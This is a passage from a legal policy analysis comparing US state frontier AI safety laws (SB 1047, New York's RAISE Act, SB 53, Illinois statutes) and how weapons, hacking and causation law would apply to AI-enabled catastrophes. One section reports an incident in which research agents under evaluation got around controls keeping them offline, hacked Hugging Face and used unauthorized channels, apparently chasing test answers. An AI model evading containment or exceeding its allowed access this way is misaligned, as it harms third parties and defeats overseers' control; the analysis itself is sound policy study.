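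Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on basic functions if a large model performed them. This was true of the bill's procedural requirements. A developer whose large model answered routine customer questions would have needed a protocol, tests and an audit. But the ban applied only if the risk was unreasonable. And the setting of any one use reveals little about the danger of releasing a general-purpose model, because a person seeking help with a pathogen can use the same chatbot that a bank uses.

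Last, he argued that regulation should be based on empirical study of what AI systems can do and how they are developing. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He did not reject the idea of forbidding an unreasonable risk, so it is unclear from the veto whether he would have signed a ban that covered a better-chosen set of models.

Newsom asked academic experts to do that study, and their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026), the California report was the first to set out the approach known as "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government has the power to check their claims.

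### New York's shorter ban

New York legislators passed a similar bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, it would have required disclosure and barred releases that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It left out SB 1047's shutdown duty, checks on cloud customers and new state board.

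The bill required a large developer to install appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm before deploying a frontier model. A separate clause forbade the developer to deploy the model if doing so would create such a risk. Deployment included the developer's own use of the model, unless that use was reasonably necessary to develop or evaluate it.

The two clauses have different effects when the best available safeguards are not good enough. Suppose a developer installs every filter and access control that experts recommend, but tests show that determined users can still get usable instructions for making a pathogen. If the law only required appropriate safeguards, the developer could argue that it had complied. The ban on deployment would have barred it from releasing the model if the remaining risk was still unreasonable.

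New York's wording also gave developers a possible defense that was less clear in California's. The test in SB 1047 was whether there was an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or enable harm, while New York's was whether deploying the model would "create" an unreasonable risk. A developer whose rivals already sold equally capable models could have argued that one more would add little danger. If every developer made that argument, each release might look acceptable even though the combined risk was high.

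New York's attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, even if no harm had occurred. SB 1047 capped penalties at a percentage of the cost of training compute, which gives the same amounts for a model with $100 million of compute. For a $1 billion model, California's cap on a first penalty would have been $100 million, so New York's fixed amounts favored the companies that spent most on training.

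### Signed in December, rewritten in March

Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet acted on the bill in October 2025, according to CCIA. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, a disclosure law, and Hochul wanted New York's act to resemble it. A New York governor can negotiate a "chapter amendment", in which the governor signs a bill as passed and legislators agree to change it with a second bill in the next session. The sponsors had a weak bargaining position, because a veto would have left New York with no frontier AI law.

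Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on those terms. The ban on unreasonable risk became law in New York, but there was already a political agreement to remove it. The amending bill, S 8828, followed in March 2026 and deleted both the duty to install safeguards and the ban on deployment. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million and $3 million.

### What took the ban's place

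The new text was based on SB 53, which requires a frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk from its internal use of models. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model.

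In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's amended act generally gives developers 72 hours to report. California's law also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. None of these rules requires a developer to withhold a model because its risk is too high.

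Illinois adopted much the same system in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law "closely mirrors" California's framework, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the three states' definitions, duties and enforcement nearly identical. The main difference is that large developers in Illinois must hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. SB 1047 would also have required annual audits, but SB 53 does not.

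OpenAI endorsed SB 315. On the day the Illinois House passed it, the company published a governance framework designed to match the three states' requirements, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Only a handful of models now exceed the 10²⁶ threshold, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. When California was debating SB 1047, the largest known models had used about a tenth of that much compute.

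Views differ on whether disclosure is a sensible first step or a retreat. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell reports that technology industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that the law lost safety and liability provisions.

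Bailey's argument works better against rules that prescribe particular tests or safeguards, which can become obsolete within months, than against a flexible standard such as a ban on unreasonable risk. The better argument for disclosure is that officials do not yet know enough to apply that standard well. Ziosi describes the problem as a choice between acting early, which risks locking in bad policy, and waiting for evidence while the danger grows. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. In the year after it passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

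### Punishing a false or broken promise

California, like New York, can penalize a large developer that breaks its own framework. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The same maximum applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. A developer has a defense if its statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances.

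Suppose a developer's framework promises that before it releases any model that could help make a nerve agent, outside experts will try to defeat the model's safeguards. If the developer releases such a model without that test, it has broken its framework. If it then announces that the experts approved the safeguards, it has also made a false statement. The attorney general can prove both violations by comparing the developer's documents with what happened, without showing that the model was dangerous.

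If the framework instead promised only to "consider" outside testing, the developer could consider it, decide against it, release the same model and describe its decision truthfully without breaking that promise, however great the risk. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to block either release, because the ban did not depend on what the developer had promised. Skipping a promised test of a harmless model can break SB 53, but it would not have broken the ban.

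This gives companies a reason to promise less. SB 53 limits the problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, but it lets developers decide how strict their commitments are. They can also change those commitments if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small for companies of this size, at no more than $1 million per violation.

Consumer protection law offers another route, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the commission might punish AI developers for breaking the public commitments they made at the White House in September 2026. The same reasoning could apply to promises in a safety framework. The commission would have to show that a promise was likely to mislead reasonable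 consumers about something that mattered to them, which may be difficult for a technical document that few customers read. It also can usually seek civil penalties only after a company violates an existing order against it.

A developer can be punished for breaking its promises only if someone notices. Illinois's audits should help, since an outsider will check each large developer's compliance every year. But an auditor checking for compliance may have to give a good report to a developer that follows a weak framework.

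In September 2026, Newsom signed two California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary state credential for verification organizations. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would compromise their objectivity. Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor.

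Nine days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up some of the deadlines and asked an expert group how to strengthen California's AI safety laws. The order also raised the possibility of placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. SB 1047 would have required developers, before they began training a model, to have a way to shut it down.

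## Which harms and which routes to harm would a prohibition cover?

California's SB 1047, the first version of New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 all define catastrophe with two tests, and a disaster generally has to pass both before the law applies. It must cause a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, and an AI model must have contributed to it in one of the ways the law lists.

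The table compares SB 1047 as the California Legislature passed it, the first print of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate, and SB 53, whose text appears in the legal database Counsel Stack.

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act, first text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Critical harm | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| People | "Mass casualties" | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | More than 50 dead or seriously injured |
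| Damage | At least $500 million | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| Single incident required | No | No | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Creation or use, with mass casualties | Creation or use | Expert-level help with creation or release |
| Cyberattacks | On critical infrastructure, by the model or with its precise instructions | Only as an autonomous crime | Only without meaningful human oversight |
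| Other autonomous conduct | Serious crimes, if a human had done the same | Serious crimes, if a human had done the same | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, if a human had done the same; evading control |
| Other harms of similar severity | Included | Not included | Not included |
| Lawful federal activity | No exclusion in the definition | Duties give way to conflicting federal contracts | Excluded |

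### Counting casualties and damage

Counting serious injuries as well as deaths makes a large difference for some attacks. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people, severely injured about 50 and temporarily damaged the eyesight of nearly 1,000 more. The deaths alone fall below every numerical threshold in the table. If the severe injuries are counted, the attack would probably meet SB 53's threshold, but it would meet New York's only if a court treated temporary eye damage as serious. Neither text defines "serious injury". California's criminal law treats a broken bone as a serious injury, and a judge might use that definition.

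SB 1047 gave no number for "mass casualties". Federal law defines a mass killing as three or more deaths in a single incident, but the bill's drafters presumably did not intend that threshold.

The damage thresholds also leave it unclear whether lost business counts. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. The insurer Parametrix estimated that this cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion, much of it in lost business. If an AI system caused the same outage, its developer would argue that missed sales are not "damage to, or loss of, property", as SB 53 requires, although that law does count intangible property. SB 1047 required only "damage", which is easier to prove.

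SB 53 also requires all the casualties or damage to come from a single incident. If a model stole $20 million from each of 60 banks over a year, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold. SB 53 does not define "incident", so the attorney general could argue that the thefts formed one campaign and should count as a single incident.

After 11 September 2001, insurers disputed whether the two plane crashes counted as one event or two, because the World Trade Center was insured for about $3.5 billion per "occurrence". Courts and juries found one occurrence under some policies and two under others. Where they found one, the policies had defined an occurrence to include losses from "one series of similar causes". An AI statute could use similar wording, and SB 1047 partly did by covering a "series of cyberattacks".

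An engineered pandemic would probably count as a single incident even if people died over several years, because one release started it. Gradual harms are harder to classify as incidents. If companies and governments handed more and more decisions to AI systems until nobody could take them back, there might be no single incident that caused the harm.

### What the definitions leave out

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. A developer could invoke this exclusion if every fact in a model's answer was already in a library. The attorney general would reply that an organised plan is not substantially similar to facts scattered across a hundred papers.

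Under the exclusion for lawful federal activity, a developer supplying the Pentagon need not treat lawful military use of its model as a catastrophic risk. It must still consider the risk that someone steals the model from the Pentagon. The exclusion does not mention foreign armies or state police forces. New York's first text had a narrower exemption, which excused a developer only where the act's requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract, so the same model remained covered in civilian use.

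SB 53's cyber clause covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang closely directed an AI system to shut down a power grid, causing billions of dollars in damage, the attack would seem to fall outside this clause, though SB 1047 would have covered it.

SB 1047 also included "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, which would have let courts deal with disasters that legislators had not imagined. But developers could not have known in advance everything the ban covered. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025), a bill that copied most of SB 1047's definition, would have the attorney general determine which other harms count. Developers could learn these determinations before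 release if the attorney general published them, but the same official would also be responsible for suing developers.

### Extinction and irreversibility as legal terms

None of these definitions mentions extinction or irreversibility. They would cover extinction if it came about by a listed route, since it would exceed every casualty threshold. But SB 53 puts an accident that seriously injures 51 people in the same category as the death of eight billion. A court could consider the difference when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable. A drafter who wants a stricter rule for extinction, such as a lower permitted probability, has to define extinction separately.

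A drafter could borrow the federal definition of existential risk. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The act only requires officials to assess such risks, so no court has had to decide whether one exists.

A prohibition would also have to specify whether it covers catastrophes that leave survivors. "The death of all human beings" is precise, but it excludes a collapse that leaves a few thousand people alive with no realistic prospect of rebuilding. A drafter could add "or a loss of population from which humanity is unlikely to recover within 200 years". Applying that test would require a long-range forecast, although experts could at least testify about food, disease and the minimum size of a viable population. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk goes further and includes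 anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, which a judge would have no way to measure.

Irreversibility may be the more serious omission, because an irreversible event need not hurt anyone at first. An AI system might copy itself to computers around the world, so that nobody could delete it, months before it did any damage. But "irreversible" needs a careful definition, since every death is irreversible. The definition must also require more than the "irreparable harm" that courts consider before granting an injunction.

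One definition would treat a harm as irreversible if no available measure could restore the affected population, ecosystem or public institution to roughly its earlier condition within a stated time. The choice of time limit matters a great deal. Some land around Chernobyl is still closed forty years after the 1986 accident, so its contamination would be irreversible under a 25-year limit but perhaps not under a 100-year limit.

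Another test would be whether a system could be recalled, meaning that its developer or a government could find and stop every copy within, say, 30 days. Courts could apply this test before any damage occurred by examining the developer's shutdown tools and its control over the model's weights. But a model with published weights would fail immediately, even if it were harmless. To avoid banning all open models, a drafter would have to combine the test with severity, for example by forbidding developers to release a model that could not be recalled if it posed a material risk of critical harm.

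### Biological weapons

Weapons laws already forbid much of the conduct that legislators working on AI fear. But they were written for people who want weapons, and most require prosecutors to prove that the defendant acted "knowingly".

18 U.S.C. 175 makes it a crime to knowingly develop, produce, acquire or possess a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon, or to knowingly assist a foreign state or an organization in doing so. The maximum sentence is life in prison. A lesser offence covers knowingly possessing an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justifies.

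An AI developer that did not intend to help with a crime would rarely be guilty as an accomplice. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that an accomplice must intend to help bring about the crime and must know about it in advance. A developer may know that a few of its millions of users have terrible plans without knowing that it is helping one of them make a weapon.

Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer might meet this test if it strongly suspected a particular customer of misuse and switched off its monitoring for that reason, but it would not if it had never thought to monitor.

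The closest existing law on instructions is 18 U.S.C. 842(p), which forbids teaching people how to make weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to be used for a violent federal crime or knows that the particular recipient intends to use it that way. A chatbot's developer will usually have neither.

The government can also get an injunction against someone who is preparing a biological weapon, but releasing a chatbot doesn't count as preparing one. An AI statute would fill this gap by prohibiting releases that create an unreasonable danger, whether or not the developer knew about a plot.

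### Chemical weapons

The chemical weapons statute, 18 U.S.C. 229, is broader. It forbids anyone to knowingly develop, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to knowingly assist any person "in any way" to do so. The government can seek civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation as well as prison sentences, but it must prove a knowing violation.

Whether a substance is a chemical weapon depends largely on its purpose. Many toxic chemicals have ordinary industrial uses, and the statute exempts them if the type and quantity suit a peaceful purpose. A developer whose model answers a chemistry question usually cannot know which chemicals the customer has, how much of them, or what the customer intends to do with them.

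Courts may also read the statute more narrowly than its words suggest. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman spread irritating chemicals on the car, mailbox and door of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the chemical weapons law to cover such a local assault.

The statute and an AI prohibition would therefore overlap only partly. The statute can be used to punish a poisoner who kills two people, which is far below the AI laws' thresholds. An AI prohibition could stop a developer from releasing a model that made mass poisoning much easier, even if the developer hoped nobody would attempt it.

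### Nuclear weapons

Under 42 U.S.C. 2122, nobody may knowingly participate in developing an atomic weapon, or make, acquire or use one, without federal authority. Another statute, 18 U.S.C. 831, applies to people who intentionally receive, possess, transfer or disperse nuclear material without authority in dangerous circumstances. Neither statute covers an AI developer that handles no nuclear material and knows of no weapons project.

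Nuclear law also controls information, which is unusual. The Atomic Energy Act restricts data about the design and manufacture of atomic weapons, and the government has long claimed that this includes ideas private citizens work out for themselves. 42 U.S.C. 2274 makes it a crime to disclose such data with "reason to believe" that someone will use it to injure the United States or to give a foreign country an advantage.

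"Reason to believe" is easier to prove than knowledge, so this law might apply to a developer that ignored clear signs that its model was revealing weapons data to a foreign government. No court appears to have decided whether a company "discloses" what its model generates. A prosecutor would also have to link the disclosure to the injury or foreign advantage. An AI statute could omit this requirement. Existing law leaves a smaller gap here than it does for biological or chemical weapons.

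### Cyberattacks

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. 1030, is the main federal hacking law. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by knowingly sending code or commands. Recklessness is enough for one of the damage offences, but only if the defendant first intentionally accessed the computer without authorization.

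If an AI agent unexpectedly hacks a stranger's network, its developer has not intentionally accessed that network, even if the developer was reckless in letting the agent run. A human who did the same thing as the agent would be committing a crime, but software cannot be a defendant.

The federal hacking law lets some victims sue for compensation, but not for the negligent design or manufacture of software. Victims of such negligence would have to rely on other claims, such as ordinary negligence under state law. A prohibition on unreasonable risk would cover this kind of carelessness.

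The act also exempts lawfully authorized work by American law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Most of the weapons statutes have similar exceptions for the government, so SB 53's exclusion of lawful federal activity follows an old pattern.

### Autonomous weapons

Once a person switches on a lethal autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous weapons and that some autonomous weapons do not use AI. Diplomats have worked from a definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a UN expert group's draft, which describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components. A general-purpose AI model could be one of those components, but it is not a weapon by itself.

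No federal statute generally forbids the American military to build or use autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and requires senior officials to review certain systems. A defense secretary can rewrite the directive, and victims cannot sue to enforce it.

The laws of war do apply. As Anews explains, armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. A commander who deliberately attacks civilians with an autonomous weapon commits a war crime, but a developer that wrongly believed its targeting software was accurate probably does not, because war crimes generally require a guilty state of mind.

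A 2018 federal law forbids private citizens from operating an armed drone without permission from the Federal Aviation Administration, with a civil penalty of up to $25,000. It applies to the operator, not the company whose model steers the drone. The UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organizations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people.

An AI prohibition could fill the civilian gap by forbidding the release of a model that made such attacks much easier. The existing drafts would do little to restrict armies. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity. Under SB 1047 and the first RAISE text, the test was whether the system's conduct would be a crime if a human had committed it, and killing an enemy soldier in battle usually is not a crime.

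American policy is firmer on nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025, Congress adopted a related policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out such a decision.

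These are statements of policy and do not create offences with penalties. In 2023 Ted Lieu, who later co-wrote the AI Kill Switch Act, and other legislators proposed a bill to forbid federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass the bill.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The UN expert group agreed on a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Before the convention's review conference that November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others.

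The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement, which gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Some delegations had objected even to the word "negotiate", and the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

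Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding treaty was still possible. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement (WFTV, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*). Even a successful protocol would bind only the countries that ratified it, and each would need domestic law to control private developers.

### Loss of human control

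No federal criminal statute forbids a company from losing control of an AI system. If the system kills someone, prosecutors must find a person or company with a guilty state of mind.

That state of mind need not be an intention to kill. In 2020 the utility Pacific Gas and Electric pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected power line started a wildfire in California. A developer that ignored obvious warnings might face the same charge. But prosecutors could not bring those counts until 84 people had died, and the fine was only about $3.5 million. An AI statute would probably add more for this pathway than for any other, because existing criminal law covers so little conduct before someone gets hurt.

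SB 1047 and the first RAISE text treated a model's conduct as if a human had done it. This works well enough for physical acts but less well for mental states. Suppose an agent shuts down a hospital's computers to free up processing power for its task, and patients die. A human who did this might be guilty of murder or manslaughter, depending on what he knew and wanted. A court would have to decide what knowledge to attribute to the agent, or whether to compare only the acts.

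SB 53 avoids this difficulty by also listing a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, whether or not the same conduct would be a crime if a human did it. The law does not define control, so a chatbot that ignores an instruction to stop might technically qualify, but the casualty and damage thresholds exclude such trivial cases.

### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

The internal evaluation that led to the July 2026 breach used ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well AI agents can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. The models, mainly one research model, got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

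Hugging Face's investigators believed the agent was looking for solutions to the exercises. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that they recovered about 17,600 actions over five days. The agent exploited two flaws in the company's software, and the only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests.

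Nobody has reported a death or injury, or damage close to $500 million. The table assumes that the research model was large enough for each law to cover it. The last row shows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261), a bill that combined SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk with a ban.

| Definition | Casualty threshold | Damage threshold | Listed route to harm | Reportable incident |
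|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Missed | Missed | Probably met: autonomous crime | Probably |
| RAISE Act, first text | Missed | Missed | Probably met: autonomous crime | Probably |
| SB 53 | Missed | Missed | Met: evading control, and probably an unsupervised cyberattack | Only if the models used deception |
| Illinois SB 3261 | Missed | Missed | Met: evading control, and probably an unsupervised cyberattack | Probably |

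OpenAI's agents also accessed other companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). SB 53's single-incident rule might prevent the attorney general from adding together the damage from those intrusions, but the known damage would probably fall below the threshold even if it could be combined.

The breach could still be evidence of a catastrophic risk, because SB 53 defines a risk rather than an outcome. The attorney general could argue that agents willing to hack a company for test answers might next hack a hospital or a water system. OpenAI could answer that these agents had a narrow goal. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). This helps OpenAI more on intent than on risk, since an agent can do great damage without trying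 to. A judge would need some evidence that more than 50 deaths or serious injuries were foreseeable, and the five datasets are weak evidence of that.

Reporting requirements use different wording. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text counted autonomous behavior that no user had requested as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. SB 53, the only one of the four in force that July, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models communicated through unauthorized channels, and lawyers could argue over whether that was deception or disobedience. SB 3261 would have avoided that dispute by counting any loss of control that showed the same increase in risk.

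SB 3261 would also have forbidden a large developer to "use" a model if doing so posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 1047 and the RAISE Act, it did not expressly exempt a developer's own evaluations. The missing exemption would have helped the state challenge OpenAI's tests, but it could also have discouraged useful testing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach on 16 November. He relied on much older and more general law, alleging a public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta claimed that the incident "was entirely foreseeable" (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). OpenAI's technical report may help his case, because it traced the agents' behavior to more than two months before the breach,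 according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

Neither claim requires 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The state wants an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. It alleges at least 80 incidents, and if a court counted each as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000.

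## When has an AI system "materially enabled" a catastrophe?

In a hypothetical case, a man with no scientific training spends a year making a virus and kills 200 people with it. He asks a chatbot hundreds of questions, but he also reads published papers, watches laboratory videos and buys equipment from ordinary suppliers. The deaths exceed every numerical threshold in the American laws and bills. Under SB 1047, however, the attack counts only if the chatbot "materially enabled" it, and under SB 53 only if the developer's activities "materially contributed" to it.

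Neither text defines these phrases, and no court appears to have interpreted them. A judge would look to older law on when one party is legally responsible for harm that another causes.

### Causation when someone else commits the crime

The simplest test is but-for causation, under which the defendant's conduct is a cause of the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, judges would often have applied this test under the bill. If the man would have made the virus anyway, the developer's conduct was not a but-for cause of the deaths.

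The test gives strange results when two causes would each have been enough. If the man could have got the same help from either of two chatbots, each developer can say that he would have used the other's chatbot. The Minnesota Supreme Court faced this problem in *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), after a fire from a locomotive merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. It held that the railway was liable if its fire was a "material or substantial element" in the damage.

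That idea became the substantial factor test. Under California's jury instructions, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. Conduct usually fails the test if the same harm would have occurred without it, so the two-fires exception matters mainly when several causes, each sufficient on its own, operate together. A chatbot that the man could have used but did not is only an alternative, so a judge might refuse to apply the exception.

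The man's own crime is a further obstacle, because courts have traditionally treated a deliberate crime as a new cause that relieves an earlier, careless party of liability. They make an exception if that party should have foreseen the crime, especially if the danger of such a crime was what made its conduct careless.

*Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983) illustrates the exception. A high school left dangerous chemicals unsecured, two teenage employees stole some and left them outside, and an eight-year-old boy found them and was burned. New York's highest court held that the theft did not excuse the school, because theft was the risk the school should have guarded against.

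Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued companies that made the ammonium nitrate in the bomb. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled against them, holding that the bombers' crime broke the chain of causation, partly because few people could build such a complicated bomb. An AI developer would cite this decision, but the court's reasoning may be weaker when a capable chatbot can help more people with the complicated parts.

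### Why aiding and abetting is harder to prove

A person who aids and abets a crime or another wrong shares responsibility for it. The US Supreme Court has recently made clear that this rule rarely makes an ordinary business liable, even when it knows that some customers are criminals.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the group had used the platforms to recruit and raise money, that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it, and that their algorithms recommended the group's content. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing, and that the companies had treated the Islamic State much like any other user.

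*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) concerned guns that traffickers bought in the United States for Mexican drug cartels. Federal law blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over other people's crimes, so Mexico had to show that the makers had knowingly broken the law. It alleged that they aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers they knew were unscrupulous. The court again ruled unanimously for the companies. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the companies had helped with, and failing to police independent dealers was not enough.

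An AI developer that offers the same chatbot to millions of people would probably win under both decisions, because the developer does not take part in any user's plans.

"Materially enable" appears to be broader because it concerns what the model contributes to the harm, whatever the developer knew or wanted. The developer's fault is a separate question, which depends on whether the risk was unreasonable. SB 1047 also used "materially enabled" as an alternative to "caused", and judges try to give each word in a statute its own meaning, so "enabled" most naturally covers help with somebody else's act. Weapons attacks almost always involve a human criminal, so the bill's weapons clause would have had little effect if the attacker's choice always broke the chain of causation.

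Under the RAISE Act as New York legislators passed it in June 2025, harm that an attacker chose to cause could be attributed to an AI developer only if three conditions were met. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the attacker's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities, and better design, security or safety procedures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. Read strictly, "probable" would have excluded most terrorism, because an attack can be foreseeable and still be unlikely. The 2026 amendment removed this text before any court could interpret it.

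### Enabling, contributing and expert-level help

"Materially" could set a low bar or a high one. In *Bonnington Castings v. Wardlaw* (1956), a British case about a worker who became ill from breathing silica dust, the House of Lords treated any contribution that was more than negligible as material. American judges need not follow that decision. A developer would argue for something close to but-for causation, because "enable" usually means "make possible".

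An early draft of SB 1047 covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Under that wording, the state would have had to show only that AI made the attack much easier, not that the attack was impossible without it. The final bill dropped the phrase, and either side could have cited the change in court.

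In the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a risk counts only if the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model would "materially contribute" to the harm. For weapons, the model must also provide "expert-level assistance". For now, these words mainly determine which risks a developer must address in its safety framework, but a future ban could copy them.

The wordings can lead to different results. The table assumes that each user goes on to kill more than 100 people with a biological weapon.

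| What the chatbot did | "Materially enabled" | "Expert-level assistance" and "materially contribute" |
|---|---|---|
| Taught a novice basic sterile technique, without which he would have failed | Probably met | Probably not met, because the help was elementary |
| Told a virologist something advanced that she already knew | Probably not met | Probably not met, because the help made no difference |
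| Worked out why a novice's experiments kept failing, after which they succeeded | Probably met | Probably met |
| Saved a virologist six months of work that she could have done herself | Open to dispute | Probably met |

Examinations are useful evidence of whether a model can give expert-level help. The Virology Capabilities Test contains 322 questions about laboratory problems. Leading virologists averaged 22 percent on portions of it, while recent models scored 55 to 61 percent without human help, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices working with AI scored only 28 percent. A model can therefore be capable of expert-level help while its users get much less from it, and what users get matters more to whether the model materially contributes to an attack.

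### Information that anyone could have found

Both laws exclude harm from information that is already public. SB 1047's exclusion, as it appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied if the information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from a source other than a covered model.

It is unclear whether "accessible" means that an ordinary person could find the information or could use it. Suppose a chatbot explains a method from a published virology paper to someone who could have downloaded the paper but not understood it. The exclusion protects the developer if "accessible" means findable, but if it means usable, the developer may be responsible for making the method understandable.

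The word "accessible" favors the developer, since people normally call a document accessible when they can get hold of it. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* similarly gives "easily googleable" instructions as an example of what the bill excluded. But the attorney general could reply that the legislature must have mentioned an ordinary person for a reason. A layman can download a technical paper as easily as a scientist can, so the phrase adds little unless it concerns skill in searching or understanding.

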